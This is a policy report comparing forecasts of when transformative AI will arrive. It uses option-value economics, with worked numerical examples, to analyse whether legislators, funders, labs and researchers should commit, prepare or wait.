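# Acting Early or Waiting When the Arrival Date of Transformative AI Is Uncertain

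## What the forecasts say and what there is to decide

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technical progress. Informed people's forecasts of when it will arrive range from next year to the next century, and the evidence does not settle which is right. Legislators, funders, AI companies and researchers must still make choices now whose value depends on the date. For example, a law that takes four years to come into force is of little use if the AI it regulates arrives in two.

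An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated threshold. A proper timeline gives probabilities for a range of dates rather than a single date. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2029, a 50% chance by 2038, and still leave 10% for the next century. Much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people who have different thresholds in mind or are describing different parts of nearly the same forecast.

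### How the threshold moves the date

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy institute RAND, reports the two headline medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. They were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour.

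Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by noting that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. A machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job, and the same review reports that rewording a question about the same threshold can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The answers also change over time. A survey only one year earlier produced medians of 2060 and 2164.

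Forecasters who expect transformative AI soon tend to use thresholds that would be crossed inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses several. Its "Automated Coder" is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a higher threshold, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is higher still and is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

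The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), calls AI transformative once it could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to take effect before it, and later ones are likely to be heavily disrupted. He admits that the threshold is vague, but it is still useful to someone planning far ahead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common name for AI at about the human level, is used loosely, and a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualify. This report uses "transformative AI" in Ord's sense unless it names a forecaster's own threshold.

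Which threshold matters depends on the decision. A labour ministry needs to know when employers will replace staff with AI. A body worried about losing control of AI needs to know when the best system inside a laboratory will be capable enough to pose that risk, whether or not anyone is selling it. That may happen years before employers replace staff.

### Reading a lopsided forecast

A forecaster can express a timeline by spreading 100 points of probability over the coming years. The *mode* is the year that gets the most points. The *median* is the date with half the points before it. The *80% interval* runs from the date with 10 points before it to the date with 90 before it, so the forecaster allows a one-in-five chance that the arrival date falls outside it. Timelines have a long tail to the right, because AI cannot arrive earlier than today but can be late by any amount. The median therefore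 falls well after the mode, whereas the two would coincide on a symmetrical curve.

Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the best-known forecasters of early arrival. In his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which Ord reproduced in early 2026, the most likely year is 2028. But Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Divided by American presidential term, the forecast gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Someone who plans only for 2028, or only for the most likely term, is planning for a case that Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

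Ord's own curve has a similar shape but is more spread out. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

A forecaster whose probability distribution has a long tail can keep answering "about four years" for quite some time without contradicting himself. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about four years away. He had placed 63% of his probability before January 2033 and 13% in the presidential term from then to January 2037. If the event he forecast has not happened by January 2033, 37% of his original probability will remain, and his new median will be the date by which half of that, 18.5 points, is used up. The presidential term covers only 13 of those points, so with no other news his median would fall after January 2037, more than four years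 away.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI appears in 2027, and many readers took the year as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year at publication and that its medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median also moved, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August and December 2030 in January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

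### Where the main forecasts stand in late 2026

During 2026 Kokotajlo's group reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecasts, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), were only slightly earlier than those. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that all of the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In the forecast that Ord reproduced, Kokotajlo's probability for the same event by the same date was somewhere between 10% and 27%.

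The main cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it has historically (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR), and guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

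A surprise that large is a reason to revise one's expectations, but also to doubt the model that produced it. The group says it published in haste and warns that its modelling may contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Its simpler extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but many of them draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. This assumption is critical for a legislature, which could itself intervene.

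A second estimate from people close to the technical work is more cautious. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. That is nearly double its author's previous figure of about 15%, and the author describes the guesses as fairly unstable.

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, runs two questions that people often confuse. The easier one concerns "weakly general" AI, which The Decoder describes as a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, including the math section of an American university entrance test and exploring a complex video game. The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Barnett (2020) opened, requires among other things that a system reliably pass a two-hour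 Turing test in which judges ask deliberately difficult questions to try to tell machine from human. In October 2025 the crowd's forecast for the harder question was October 2033, and by the second half of 2026 it was November 2030. The forecast for the easier one barely moved over the same period, from August to September 2027.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports far later forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The institute's researchers asked members when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The researchers defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median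 expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens by then, a median date of 2050. Multiplying the conditional forecasts by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' forecasts imply that AGI becomes more likely than not some years after 2050.

| Forecast | When made | Threshold | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 10–15 years from wording alone |
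| AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Not given |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half 2039–2065 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Not given |
| Toby Ord, in Forethought | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval about 2029–2126 |
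| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI | November 2030 | Middle half March 2028–October 2036 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | Middle half September 2026–November 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in Forethought | Early 2026 | AI as good as top experts | 2030 | 80% interval 2027 to past 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown | Not given |
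| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, absent a deliberate slowdown | Not given |

Recent experience somewhat favours forecasts of early arrival over those of late arrival. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. The panel's own forecasts fit this pattern. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

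Still, eighteen months of near-term predictions are a weak test of anyone's view about 2050. No AGI forecast has reached its target date yet, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can check whether AGI forecasters are well calibrated. A forecaster could be right about which software tasks AI will do next year and wrong about how far that is from running a laboratory, let alone an economy.

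### What "short" and "long" now mean

People usually sort these views into two camps, short timelines and long timelines. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, represents the first. In January 2025 he said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a month later he said that something comparable would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, represents the second, with a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

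Twenty years used to count as a short timeline, as Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in her 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. In Ord's summary of the essay, a short timeline meant 10 to 20 years before the release of ChatGPT, and people who held one argued that preparation should begin because it could take a long time. People with long timelines expected no sign of AGI within 30 years, and perhaps none within the century, so they considered work on controlling advanced AI premature. Now a short timeline means five years or less, and many of the staunchest sceptics expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

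The timelines now called long are roughly the ones that used to be called short, but people still draw the same conclusions from the labels. Someone who says in 2026 that there is no hurry because AGI is 15 years away is drawing a conclusion that used to go with forecasts of 30 years or more, from a forecast that was once used to argue for starting immediately. That older argument may have been a poor one, but a sceptic now has to answer it.

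Here, a short timeline puts most of its probability on the next few years, a long timeline puts most of it decades away, and a broad timeline puts substantial probability on both. Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold a broad timeline, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident that the other side is mistaken, and because most individual forecasters already have wide curves. The first reason is weaker if some forecasters have better records than others, as Todd's scoring indicates, because their views then deserve more weight. The second still holds after the November update, which leaves a 35–65% chance, before allowing for a deliberate slowdown, that AI better than the top experts arrives in 2028 or later.

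### Committing, preparing and waiting

When forecasts vary this widely, a decision-maker can do one of three things. One is to make a *commitment*, a choice that is hard to reverse. A legislature commits when it passes a detailed statute requiring a licence for any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Companies and regulators then plan around that threshold, and changing it takes another statute.

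*Preparation* makes later choices possible or easier without settling which one to make. For example, a funder can pay for a standing team of independent evaluators, whose skills will be useful whether the government later decides to license advanced models, halt them or leave them alone.

*Waiting* means putting off both until more is known. For example, a researcher is waiting if she stays in her current job, doesn't retrain, and plans to check the forecasts again in a year.

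Preparation and commitment differ in how much would be lost by reversing them, and both can apply to the same subject. For example, a laboratory prepares to pause a training run when it drafts and rehearses a procedure for doing so, and commits to pausing when it signs a binding agreement with its rivals to pause at a given level of capability.

These four decision-makers would choose differently even if they agreed on every date. Sarma and colleagues note that identical forecasts can lead to different decisions because people differ in what they value, what they can do and how much risk they will bear. A legislature moves slowly, but it is the only one of the four that can change the date by law. A funder can fund preparations for several possible futures at once, but it can spend its endowment only once. A laboratory sees its own systems before anyone else does, and its competitors may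 not wait for it.

The researcher has one career and cannot split it into a portfolio. If she begins a five-year doctorate in 2026, the chance that transformative AI arrives before she finishes is about one in five on Ord's forecast and better than even on Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which uses a somewhat different threshold.

### Three claims about what follows

The first claim is that uncertainty itself raises the value of effort now. The main reason, given by Ord, is that the uncertainty is very unlikely to lift until the events are upon us, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible. The usual advice to someone unsure about a burdensome step is the opposite, to wait and learn more. Both can't be right about the same decision, and which one is right depends largely on whether the effort is a commitment or a preparation.

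The second claim is that short timelines demand urgency. Sarma and colleagues accept it, noting that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years and that most institutional preparation would then have to happen in far less time. Lifland and colleagues go further and call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing of frontier development, followed by an international agreement. But a short timeline also removes options. Measures that take five years to work are worth little if transformative AI arrives in two, so acting urgently has to involve selecting measures rather than speeding all of them up.

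The third claim is that long timelines make early commitments likely to be wrong. Ord observes that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, it will be under a president nobody can now name, perhaps from companies that do not yet lead the field, and after nine years of change in the underlying technology. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. A statute drafted around the systems and firms of 2026 could easily fail to cover the ones that matter in 2035. But some of the most valuable projects, such as founding a research field, need most of a decade to mature and require commitment from the people who undertake them.

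Anyone with a broad timeline has to take all three of these claims into account at once, rather than siding with one camp. On Ord's figures, there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years and an even chance that it takes more than twelve.

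## When waiting is worth more than acting

In the 1970s, economists thinking mostly about wilderness and roads began to work out when the usual advice to wait and learn more is sound. Their central idea is *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build there next year, but it cannot restore the valley once it has built. If people will know more next year about how much the wilderness is worth to them, leaving the valley alone has extra value because it lets them use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this the quasi-option value. Even a planner who cares only about average outcomes should count it, because it does not depend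 on a dislike of risk.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem involving a ring road around Paris whose route threatened public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain quantity with its average in their calculations. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible option too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book brought a related idea from finance to a wide audience. A company that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it builds. Even a profitable factory can therefore be worth postponing, because its income must cover the value of the lost option as well as the cost of construction. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* sets out the two conditions the argument needs, which are that the company cannot get its money back and that it can delay.

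The two concepts differ slightly. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains that quasi-option value is what learning adds once someone has decided to postpone. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the whole net gain from being able to postpone, compared with having to choose now or never. Both lead to roughly the rule in Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) that it makes sense to invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

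### A rule that is worth adopting and still worth delaying

Suppose there is a 30% chance that some danger from AI is real, and that it would do 100 units of harm. A rule that completely prevents the danger costs 20 units, which nobody can recover once the rule is in place. Never adopting the rule costs 30 units on average, so adopting it now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by 10 units.

But the legislature can also wait. Suppose that waiting reveals whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the legislature pays nothing. If it is, the legislature adopts the rule, but there is a probability *q* that the danger strikes before the rule takes effect. The average cost of waiting is then

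0.3 × [100*q* + 20(1 − *q*)] = 6 + 24*q*.

| *q* | Adopt now | Never adopt | Wait | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 10.8 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 20 | 30 | 15.6 | Wait |
| 0.58 | 20 | 30 | About 20 | Nearly a tie |
| 0.8 | 20 | 30 | 25.2 | Adopt now |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 30 | Adopt now |

At *q* = 0.2, adopting the rule now is better than doing nothing but much worse than waiting. There is a 70% chance that the rule is unnecessary, in which case waiting saves its cost of 20, so the average saving is 14. But if society waits, the danger may strike first, causing a loss of 100 instead of 20. This extra loss of 80 has a probability of 0.3 × *q*, so it averages 24*q*. Waiting is better as long as 24*q* is less than 14, or until *q* reaches about 0.58.

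At *q* = 0.2, the quasi-option value is 14, the amount the legislature saves by learning. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 9.2, the amount by which waiting beats adopting the rule now.

The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the danger would do 1,000 units of harm rather than 100 and nothing else changes, adopting the rule now is better once *q* is above about 5%. Someone worried about a catastrophe and someone worried about biased hiring software could agree on the probability of danger, the cost of the rule and the value of *q*, and both be right to give opposite advice about waiting.

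The example also assumes that waiting reveals the truth. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Suppose waiting has some chance of revealing whether the danger is real, and a legislature that learns nothing adopts the rule anyway. At *q* = 0.2, waiting is better only if the chance of learning is above about one in three.

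Ord claims that uncertainty about AI timelines is very unlikely to be resolved in time. If the same is true of uncertainty about the dangers, that is a strong objection to waiting. However, a legislature could well learn that a particular kind of misuse is real without learning anything about when transformative AI will arrive, and for many rules it needs to know about the misuse rather than the arrival date.

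### How timelines change the answer

Timelines affect this calculation through *q*, the probability that the warning time is shorter than the lead time, in which case the harm occurs before the measure takes effect. *Warning time* is the time from a recognisable sign of danger to the harm itself. *Lead time* is the time from the decision to adopt a measure to when it takes effect.

For example, suppose that a law takes four years to come into force and that, after the first clear sign of danger, the harm has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. If the average warning time is eight years, *q* is about 0.39 and waiting costs 15.4. If faster AI progress cuts the average warning time to two years, *q* rises to 0.86 and waiting costs 26.8, more than the 20 it costs to adopt the rule now. The two options cost the same when the average warning time is about four and a half years.

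The value of *q* depends on how quickly AI goes from showing a danger to causing it, so a short timeline does not guarantee a high *q*. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 but thinks it will arrive abruptly should also use a high *q*. Still, short timelines and a high *q* usually go together, because if AI makes the same progress in less time, there is less time between the warning sign and the harm, while legislatures take as long as before to act.

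Preparation lowers *q*. If officials draft the law and train inspectors beforehand, they might cut the lead time from four years to one. With an average warning time of two years, *q* then falls back from 0.86 to 0.39, and waiting costs 15.4 again. So preparing and then waiting beats adopting the rule now if preparation costs less than about 4.6.

People with broad timelines can use an average *q*, because the cost of waiting rises linearly with *q*. Suppose *q* is 0.9 if transformative AI arrives within five years and 0.3 if it arrives later (both figures are invented). With Ord's one-in-five chance of early arrival, the average *q* is 0.42 and waiting costs about 16. A forecaster who puts the chance of early arrival at one in two gets an average of 0.6 and should adopt the rule now, though waiting would cost only slightly more (20.4 rather than 20).

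These numbers are not a basis for policy, because the real *q* depends on whether dangers from AI would become apparent in time. But the example does identify what people need to estimate. Whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2040 matters to this decision only if the answer changes the probability of danger, the size of the harm, or *q*.

### Which choice cannot be undone

Waiting did so well in the example because the legislature could not recover the cost of its rule. For Arrow and Fisher, the irreversible choice was to build on the valley, so their theory favoured protecting it. People can therefore use option value to argue for either acting early or waiting on AI, depending on whether they think the rule or the damage is harder to reverse.

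Climate economists have faced this problem for decades. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy that pull in opposite directions. A policy that makes power companies install expensive equipment imposes sunk costs, which nobody can recover if warming turns out to be less harmful than expected, and this favours waiting. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and can permanently damage ecosystems, which favours acting early, sometimes even when a conventional analysis finds the policy too expensive.

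In Pindyck's basic model, a pollutant builds up and slowly decays, and the harm done by each unit of it fluctuates at random over time. A government can end emissions by paying a sunk cost. Under conventional cost-benefit analysis, the government should do so as soon as the present value of the harm from further emissions equals the cost of stopping them. Pindyck shows that it should wait until the harm exceeds the cost by some margin, because the harm may yet fall, and that this margin grows with uncertainty. If the discount rate is 4%, the harm has no overall trend and its annual volatility is 20%, then under his formula the harm must reach twice the break-even level before the government should act.

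This result strongly favours waiting, but the model suits some dangers from AI better than others. In the model, the harm changes gradually and the government can always act later. This reasonably describes job losses or misinformation, but not an AI takeover, after which there would be no later decision for waiting to improve.

The economist Charles Kolstad included both kinds of irreversibility in models that Pindyck summarises. When the pollution is permanent and the policy has no sunk cost, the prospect of faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start. When part of the policy's cost is sunk, that prospect can be a reason to pollute either less or more at the start. So a government can't decide whether to act or wait from uncertainty alone. It has to compare how much it would lose by acting too early with how much it would lose by waiting too long.

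Even when only one choice is irreversible, the case for keeping options open does not always hold. Arrow and Fisher's and Henry's results apply to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road. For measures that a government can adopt by degrees, Larry Epstein gave a sufficient condition in 1980 under which the prospect of learning still favours flexibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had generally recognised. The effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

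The value of waiting also depends on what people are uncertain about. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) extends Pindyck's model to a government that doesn't know whether the harm from pollution is trending up or down. The government watches the harm and cuts emissions once it is confident enough that the trend is upward. On average, it acts later when the random fluctuations are larger and earlier when the unknown trend is steeper. If this carries over to AI, erratic year-to-year results are a reason to wait longer, but uncertainty over whether harm is about to grow very fast or fade away is a reason to act sooner.

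Suppose that, if the danger proves unreal, the legislature in the worked example can repeal the rule and recover half of its cost. Adopting the rule now then costs 13 on average instead of 20, and waiting is better only while *q* is below about 0.29. If the legislature can recover three-quarters of the cost, adopting now costs 9.5 on average and is better even at *q* = 0.2. Pilots and adjustable limits are attractive because they are cheaper to undo.

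Most AI rules probably lie somewhere in this range. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, although companies won't get back what they spent complying with it, and competitors that left the market may not return. A worldwide ban backed by a powerful enforcement agency might be far harder to end. A catastrophe, though, would be much harder to reverse than nearly any rule, and would do much more harm. Both facts lower the value of *q* at which the legislature should stop waiting.

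### Delaying a rule and delaying the technology

So far, "waiting" has meant delaying a rule while AI development continues. In arguments over whether to pause AI, it means delaying the technology itself. That is the opposite policy because it requires a government to regulate, since competing companies are unlikely to stop on their own.

Opponents of a rule and supporters of a pause can therefore both cite option value to argue that society should wait until it knows more. The opponents want to keep the option of never paying for the rule, while the supporters want to keep the option of never releasing a dangerous system. Delaying a rule risks harm that the rule would have prevented, and delaying the technology gives up whatever good it would have done in the meantime.

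The main economic models of AI under uncertainty are about delaying the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

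In this model, society learns simply because time passes. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability that the technology will lead to disaster and, if it will, an average wait of 20 years. They assume that a disaster would cost between one and five times the output of each sector using the technology, and that half of those sectors could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. By comparison, ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch.

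Much of this slowness arises because society learns little each year. On the paper's figures, five years without a disaster lower its probability only from 20% to about 16%, and 20 years lower it to about 8%. A government following this plan for AI could not expect to learn much about the risk from a few years without a disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that faster growth can justify slower adoption for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when future benefits are growing quickly, a short delay gives up only a small share of the total. This holds only if the potential damage is large. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

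The second reason becomes extreme for technology as powerful as transformative AI. The model uses a discount rate of 4%, and the best level of adoption falls to zero as growth approaches that rate. Growth would reach 4% if it doubled from 2%. The future would then be worth so much that almost any delay seems worthwhile. This result is probably better treated as a limit of the model than as advice.

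Companies would adopt AI faster than this plan allows because they bear only part of the damage. Delaying adoption would therefore require regulation, and Acemoglu and Lensman consider sector-specific taxes on use and temporary bans in the sectors where the technology could do the most harm.

### Learning with time and learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and gives nearly the opposite advice. In his model, people must use AI to discover that it is harmful, and using it more in the first of two periods makes them more likely to find out before the second. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" because it lets society discover harms without using the technology.

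Suppose that using AI everywhere would bring benefits of 10 per period, that there is a 35% chance it also does damage of 30 per period, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. On average, using AI everywhere for one period loses 0.5. A government that could never learn whether AI does this damage should therefore not allow it to be used everywhere.

The government's best choice here depends on whether it has to use AI to learn if AI is harmless. If full use reveals this and the government can withdraw AI afterwards, it should allow full use immediately. It loses 0.5 on average in the first period, but the 65% chance that AI is harmless and brings 10 in the second is worth 5.85 today, so the expected gain is 5.35. If a laboratory test could reveal the same thing without any use, the government should keep AI out of use for the first period and avoid the loss, which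 raises the expected gain to 5.85.

The case for adopting AI quickly is weaker when the decision can't be reversed. If the government cannot withdraw AI after the first period, using it throughout the economy loses 0.95 on average, because society may be stuck with a harmful technology. It is then best to use AI in a little under half of the economy at first, which gives a fair chance of discovering any harm without exposing everyone to it.

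Gans summarises how the possibility of learning changes the best level of AI adoption in the first period. A government is optimistic if it would adopt AI on present evidence, and pessimistic if it would not.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| With time, without use | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

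The choice between these models therefore depends on where evidence about harm comes from, which differs from one harm to another. Gans thinks laboratory testing works best when a product behaves the same way after release, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a short trial might show that AI makes students' work harder to assess and less motivating to do, but be too short to show the benefits of personalised teaching over several years. A social media algorithm might also seem harmless in a trial if its wider effects on behaviour appear only after millions of people use it.

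Gans's advice holds only if society can survive and correct the harm. He writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which he says resemble the harms people feared from computers and the internet. Catastrophes are different because the event that reveals the danger may be the catastrophe itself. People also learn little from using current systems about dangers that appear only in more capable ones. For example, they might use a harmless chatbot for years and learn almost nothing about the dangers of a successor that can run a research laboratory.

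Acemoglu and Lensman are more cautious, but their assumptions are no better suited to this problem. Nobody can learn how an unbuilt system will behave just by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk, but they leave both possibilities to later work. In both models, harm comes only from deployed AI, so neither applies directly to a system that escapes human control inside the company developing it.

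A third possibility is to learn from limited trials. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require an experiment in a restricted setting, and then use the results to release the system or withdraw it. In their model, this can achieve the best outcome for society, while taxes on harm cannot, because developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. For AI, the value of this approach depends largely on whether a restricted trial can reveal the most important dangers.

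### What delaying the technology costs

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, raises a much larger objection to delay. About 62 million people die every year, many from diseases and ageing that superintelligent AI might cure. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient may reasonably put off the operation until surgeons improve, but could die in the meantime.

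Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Under these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 42 years.

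The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In later versions of the model, he gives less weight to years added to an already long life.

A more realistic version of the choice lets society delay the launch and use the time to make AI safer. Waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take. Under Bostrom's formula, the best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. With a 50% initial risk of catastrophe, society should launch immediately if safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting achieves little. If it removes 10% a year, the best delay is about nine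 years. If it removes 90%, the best delay is less than two years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

Bostrom then supposes that safety research becomes much more productive once researchers have the actual system to study. In that case, the best time to pause is after AGI becomes possible but before it is fully deployed, and the pause should often last for months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to base the launch decision on their results instead of fixing a date in advance.

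Bostrom's argument explicitly assumes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, human extinction is bad because everyone now alive would die, and the loss of future generations doesn't make it worse. Someone who also counts those generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on such a view, even very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely. He leaves a full analysis from that perspective for later work and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

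Bostrom's disagreement with those who want to halt AI is partly ethical and partly about the size of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, the risk could exceed even the 97% threshold above which launching is the wrong choice in Bostrom's simplest model.

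Bostrom's strongest practical point against delay is that an actual pause may differ greatly from the ideal one. A pause that comes too early could discredit later calls for one. It could drive development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or let hardware improve so much that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A temporary moratorium might also become permanent. If that risk is serious, it provides an option-value argument against a broad ban, because a permanent ban would remove the option of ever using the technology.

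These objections are weaker against preparing for a pause than against starting one now. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could pause on its own by using up its lead over competitors, but he observes that such leads are currently a few months. A longer pause would need agreement among companies or action by governments. If governments start drafting the necessary law only when AGI becomes possible, and the law takes four years to come into force, it will come too late for the months in which he thinks a pause would do the most good.

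## Whether a warning will come in time

A government that plans to act later, whether by passing a law or pausing development, is relying on getting a warning early enough to do so.

### Three delays

Waiting works only if the warning comes early enough for people to recognise the sign, decide on a measure, and bring that measure into effect before serious harm occurs. Suppose a danger becomes visible 24 months before it does serious harm. Officials take 6 months to agree that the sign is real, the legislature takes 18 months to pass a law, and companies get 12 months to comply. The response is ready after 36 months, which is 12 months too late.

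The earlier example of a legislature deciding whether to adopt a rule counted only the lead time. With a lead time of 12 months and an average warning of 24 months, waiting was better than adopting the rule now at a cost of 20 units. Adding the other two delays brings the total to 36 months and doubles *q*, the chance that the harm comes before the response, to 0.78. Waiting then costs 24.6 units, so adopting the rule now is better.

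| Response | Recognise + decide + take effect (months) | Result with exactly 24 months' warning | *q* if the warning averages 24 months | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing prepared | 6 + 18 + 12 = 36 | 12 months late | 0.78 | 24.6 |
| Faster recognition only | 1 + 18 + 12 = 31 | 7 months late | 0.73 | 23.4 |
| Law drafted and inspectors trained in advance | 6 + 3 + 6 = 15 | 9 months to spare | 0.46 | 17.2 |

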